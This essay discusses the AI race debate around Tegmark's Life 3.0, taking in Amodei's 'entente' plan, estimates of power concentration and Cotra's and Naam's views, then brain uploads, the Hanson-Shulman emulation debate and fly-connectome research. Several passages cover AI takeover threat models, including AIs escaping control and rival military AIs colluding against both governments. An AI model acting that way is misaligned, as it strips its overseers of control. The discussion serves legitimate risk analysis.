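By 2024 some people in Washington and the AI industry wanted a group of countries to set out to win the AI race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this plan an "entente", and Tegmark quotes his description of it at length in the essay *The Hopium Wars*. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay rivals' access to chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently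 dominant.

The case for a coalition of democracies seeking a decisive strategic advantage is that somebody may get one anyway, and it would be better for the coalition to have it than a dictatorship. If the coalition acted as one at the highest level, it would be a singleton made up of many governments.

Tegmark thinks the plan would destroy the people behind it. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race". Both sides would lose massively if either one built AGI, he says, because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He expects that if the West races, China will too, and that both will cut corners on safety.

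Tegmark concludes, quoting the film *WarGames*, that the only winning move is not to play. That is too simple if the other side plays regardless, because a country that stays out still faces whatever its rival builds. Suppose a country values winning with its AI under control at 100, a rival winning with its AI under control at 20, and a loss of control at 0. If the chance of losing control is 50% whatever the country does, and joining gives it an even chance of winning, then joining is worth 30 and staying out is worth 10. If joining makes both sides so careless that the chance of losing control rises to 90%, joining is worth only 6. The argument therefore depends on how much racing adds to the danger. One reader of the essay replied that the winning move is to reach an agreement, but doubted that governments could manage it, given their record on nuclear weapons and the climate.

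Tegmark argues that the United States and China would each restrict uncontrollable AI out of self-interest and then have reason to force other countries to follow. Even this multipolar solution would need a higher level in the hierarchy that can punish cheaters, at least for AI. In July 2026 he again appealed to self-interest, telling Democracy Now! that the Chinese government likes to be in control and would never let a company create something that could overthrow it. He also recalled that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter made nuclear agreements despite having little trust in each other, because neither wanted a nuclear war.

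In the same interview, Tegmark responded to President Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI is going to win. He said that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them", again because the smarter species tends to dominate. In 2017 he had considered it a real possibility that humans would control an intelligence explosion, and that the AI's owners might use it to take over the world. He still thinks superintelligence could lead to a single power, but he no longer expects that power to be its builders.

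Amodei has changed his position too. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes him as writing in September that companies must improve AI more slowly, because AI's growing role in building its successors could outrun people's ability to control it. That is hard to reconcile with scaling up quickly, although a coalition could still try to keep its lead while everyone slowed down. rahulxyz doubts that the companies mean it and notes that they have kept releasing stronger models.

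### Who might end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model and gives wide ranges.

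Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's government could see the danger and has the means to stop it. This is a serious objection to the Omega story, in which governments notice too late. A reader of Cotra's article similarly thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalize the AI companies.

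The 23% is not an estimate of the probability of a unipolar outcome. Twenty people could share control as rivals, which would be multipolar, and a world democracy would be unipolar without giving any small group such power. The figure also assumes that AI stays obedient, so it excludes the outcome Tegmark fears most, an AI taking over by itself. Someone who gave obedient AI only a 50% chance would cut the figure to about 12% and then have to add the chance of an AI takeover.

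Cotra sees a conflict between keeping several companies level to prevent a takeover and making AI safe, since a closer race leaves each company less time for safety. She prefers two rules. Companies would have to sell access to any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with checks to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Someone outside the company would have to verify both. Following the rule on access would also make a secret lead like the Omegas' much harder to keep.

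Naam is more confident in competition. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues that broad access to AI gives defenders tools to protect their own systems. He would like people to use AIs to check each other's AIs. In the July article *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, he accepts that a world of many AIs would have accidents and malicious use, but says plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being. He puts the burden of proof on those who say AI is different.

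His proposal works only if the AIs do not share the same faults. Cotra warns that rival militaries will probably train their AIs in broadly similar ways, and that if the training went wrong on both sides, the American and Chinese systems might cooperate against both governments. People would then lose control to a coalition of machines even though they had kept a balance of power among themselves. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. Tegmark already believes this, so having more competitors does not reassure him.

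## Cyborgs and uploaded minds

The chapter also considers whether people might become partly or wholly machine. A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a living body with technological parts. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is software that copies a particular human brain and thinks as it does. Tegmark calls uploads the extreme end of the cyborg spectrum, because only the human's software remains.

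If tiny devices could replace neurons one at a time, a person could move gradually from eyeglasses to a pacemaker to artificial brain parts and end up as software, as the word "spectrum" suggests. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers now map a brain after death, by fixing it chemically, cutting it into slices often just tens of nanometers thick and imaging them. An upload made this way would be a copy of someone who had died, perhaps someone who had never had an implant. Progress on implants is therefore weak evidence of progress on uploads.

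Tegmark takes the case for merging with machines from two futurists, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that a long life would lose much of its point if ultra-intelligent machines had to explain their discoveries to people in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering could produce only a "second-rate kind of robot", since cells would still have to build it out of proteins, and he preferred to give up the body entirely. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that nanobots and other devices would replace the digestive and endocrine systems, the blood and the heart by the early 2030s, and the skeleton, skin, brain and the rest of the body over the following two decades.

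The first of those deadlines is about five years away, and ordinary medical progress will not meet it. Surgeons implant artificial hearts, mostly to keep patients alive until a donor heart is available, and automated insulin pumps perform some of the functions of a pancreas. A healthy person would be worse off with either. Brain-computer interfaces, too, have so far restored lost abilities, for example by letting some paralyzed people move a cursor or produce speech. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings from single human neurons come only from clinical settings and cover very small volumes. Even the best electrode probes record only several thousand neurons at once, out of about 86 billion in a human brain. Kurzweil's dates might still hold if superintelligence arrived first and solved the medical problems.

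The chapter does not separate the question of whether the first human-level AGI would be an upload from the question of whether people would merge with machines once superintelligence existed. They need separate answers because uploads could become common later even if the first human-level AGI were not one.

### Would an upload come first?

Emulating a brain is attractive because, as Bostrom argues, it would need very advanced technology but no deep new theory of intelligence. A faithful upload of a programmer would also be an AGI from its first day and would already have the programmer's education.

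In a footnote, Tegmark credits Bostrom with explaining how this could start an intelligence explosion. If a company could run a copy of a leading AI developer for much less than the developer's salary, it could greatly expand its workforce, grow rich, and build better computers and eventually smarter minds. If the developer earns $200 an hour and a copy costs $20 an hour to run, the budget for 100 developers pays for 1,000 copies. If those copies halve the cost of running a copy, the same budget pays for 2,000.

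Bostrom still doubted that uploads would arrive first. He expected a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, to come before a faithful one. Even earlier, he thought, the research would probably help people build AI that borrows some of the brain's methods. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of this part of his book, an AI based on only a few insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

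Tegmark himself suspects that engineers will find a simpler design for an intelligent machine before they manage to copy the brain, because they are free of the constraints that shaped its evolution. The brain had to assemble, repair and reproduce itself, and it had to save energy because food was scarce. Evolution was under no pressure to make it easy to build or understand. His wife, Meia, likes to point out that aviation did not start with mechanical birds. Engineers first built a successful one in 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers flew, and airlines showed no interest in switching to the design, even though flapping wings use less energy.

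The analogy works well against the view that engineers must copy nature in detail, but it is weaker as a forecast. Flight depends on a few forces that the Wrights could measure in a wind tunnel, while nobody in 2017 had a comparable theory of thinking. If no such theory had emerged, copying the brain would have remained the fallback, and Tegmark accepts that uploading would become more likely if ordinary AI research failed for centuries.

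Airplanes also can't do everything birds do. They fly faster and carry more, but they can't land on a twig or heal a broken wing. AGI by definition matches people at essentially every cognitive task, so the airplane is a better analogy for AI that far exceeds people at some tasks and trails them at others. AI researchers did draw on biology. Artificial neural networks began as a rough imitation of nerve cells, much as the Wrights learned about control by watching birds twist their wings.

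Tegmark correctly predicted that the first thinking machines would need more power than the brain's 12 watts. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as about 83 million brains, though it can run many copies of a model at once.

### Copies for hire

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a November 2008 exchange in which Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, disagreed about whether one group would take over if uploads came first.

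Hanson expected dozens of groups to join the race to emulate a brain once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways to do it. The first emulations would be expensive, so their makers would simplify them while checking that they stayed sane. He thought this would easily make emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient before further gains became hard to find. Once a copy cost much less than a professional's wages, somebody would start selling copies. Customers and regulators would take months or years to adjust, and secrets would leak. He expected the world economy to grow much faster without anyone ruling it.

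Shulman replied that a project with cheap emulations would use them to do its own research. They could learn at high speed, and computers would be the only limit on the size of the team. He expressed this as an equation:

growth of knowledge = *h* × *e*

Here *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge grows. Shulman argued that ten times the hardware, perhaps from a government's server farms, could turn slow progress into an immediate explosion. His equation does not quite support that. If *h* is constant over time, a larger *h* speeds everything up proportionally but does not change the shape of the curve. With ten times the hardware, if *e* was doubling every year, it would double about every five weeks, but if progress was going to level off, it would still do so. A tenfold speed-up could still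 be enough for a project to win a race.

Hanson answered that Shulman had overlooked opportunity cost. If a copy costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100, a firm that keeps it gives up $90 in profit, so the copy costs the firm $100, the same as it would cost a rival. But this holds only while the firm can rent out more copies without lowering the price. Renting out a million copies would push the price down toward $10, and if the firm refused to rent any, its rivals could not get them. Shulman suggested that a firm could sell music, books and games made by its emulations while keeping the emulations on its own computers.

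They also disagreed about loyalty. Shulman imagined a government scanning only loyal experts, testing their copies and regularly restoring them from saved versions. Hanson expected companies to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Restoring a copy would stop its goals from drifting, but also erase whatever it had learned since the last save.

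Yudkowsky doubted Hanson's starting point. He regarded emulations as people "in silicon instead of carbon", which would give more of the same but faster. He argued that anyone who understood emulations well enough to make them a thousand times more efficient could also upgrade them. This is a strong objection because the main advantage of emulation was supposed to be that it didn't require such understanding.

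Today's AI companies use their models to improve their models, as Shulman expected. But they also rent the models to the public and so far have not kept a lead for long, which fits Hanson's account better.

Hanson developed his scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which Tegmark calls a fascinating survey. Hanson imagines vast numbers of emulations, or "ems", competing for work. Owners can copy a good worker whenever it is profitable, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Humans can no longer live on wages and must rely on what they own. Bostrom considers a similar possibility in *Superintelligence*, and Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* remarks that the result makes Malthus, who thought population growth would keep people poor, look like an optimist.

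Growth could be very fast. By Hanson's estimates, which Bostrom quotes, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. The economy would then grow 67 million times larger in a year, so the boom could not last long. But it would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic test and still leave power with many competitors, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that a fast takeoff produces a single winner.

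Even Hanson's admirers disagree about how reliable the scenario is. A reviewer for Econlib (2016) was thrilled that Hanson had written a book but did not find it rigorous, even granting that emulations were possible.

### How far brain emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. An AI trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either remember or say that it could not.

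Most of the figures below come from their report. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | complete, about ten datasets | zigzag crawling toward a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | imaged, with proofreading under way | some eye and swimming responses |
| Adult fruit fly | about 160,000 | complete for both sexes | feeding and grooming circuits, reflexes |
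| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimeter of cortex | pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimeter of cortex | tests of scale with simplified neurons |

Research on the worm gives reason not to rely on connectomes alone. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, and 40 years later nobody has a model that can do everything the worm does. One of the best, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the 300 neurons. Signals in a living worm often take different routes from those the wiring suggests, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

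The fly attracted the most attention in 2026. In 2024, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* had described a model of the whole fly brain. The model connected simple neurons according to the map and correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that used this model to find food, groom itself and eat. According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fly.

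Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. Controllers trained to imitate real flies produced the walking, and the brain model steered those controllers through a handful of neurons. The simulated vision had little effect on the fly's behavior. The Transmitter reported that two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a digital fly's body and trained the combination to move. If a worm's connectome can drive a fly's body, lifelike movement is poor evidence that the brain model is right.

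Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided that problem by training no part of their model. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord and linked them to a virtual body by two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. Across nine arenas, the fly reached 95% of 32 odor sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, it reached 18%. In tests without the virtual body, 7 of 15 pathways met all their criteria for matching the real animal.

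A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026) disputed what the navigation result meant in *The cyborg fly*. In his reconstruction of the experiment, a hand-written rule steered the fly, and the network supplied a single number for how attractive the odor was. Shuffling the connections could therefore ruin the navigation by distorting that number, even if the real wiring did not steer the fly. In his own simulations of a female and a male fly, sugar made the mouthparts extend and a leg resisted when he pushed it. But neither fly could hold itself upright, walk on six legs or fly stably without added controllers.

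So the fly's wiring produces some real behaviors, but not yet a working fly. Emulating a human is much further off. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and its neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

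Bostrom pointed out that the order in which scanning, computers and brain models mature affects how much warning people would get before uploads arrive. For the fly, the brain maps and computers are ready, but the models are behind. If human emulation reached that stage, one advance in modeling could suddenly produce uploads. For now, human uploads would first require an enormous and conspicuous scanning project.

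All this supports Tegmark's claim about the race to AGI in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that building thinking machines had proved simpler than understanding and replicating brains. Two years later, AI writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it, while the best fly models cannot walk unaided.

### Merging afterwards

In the next chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark writes that either people or superintelligent machines could work out how to make cyborgs and uploads. The human route looks slow, so the prospects for merging mostly depend on the machines, and he doubts that they would help. He notes that Neanderthals might have done very well with another 100,000 years to evolve, but *Homo sapiens* never gave them the time, and that an uploaded human might interest a superintelligence about as much as a simulated snail interests people.

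That pessimism depends on the machines being in charge. People who still controlled the machines could ask for uploading, and some clearly would. Tegmark mentions more than a hundred people who have had the company Alcor freeze their brains after death, hoping to be uploaded later. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Eon Systems wants brain emulation so that humans can flourish alongside superintelligence.

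It is less clear that merging with machines would let humans keep up with them. A cyborg's neurons would still work at their old speed, however fast its implants were. An upload could run a thousand times faster, but it would still have the same kind of mind, and Moravec's machines might still have to use baby talk with it. To match them, it would have to redesign itself so thoroughly that little of the original person might remain.

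Tegmark also doubts that everyone would have access to the technology, and he warns that being uploaded could be dangerous. In a world whose only law protected property, someone could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy for longer than a living body could survive.
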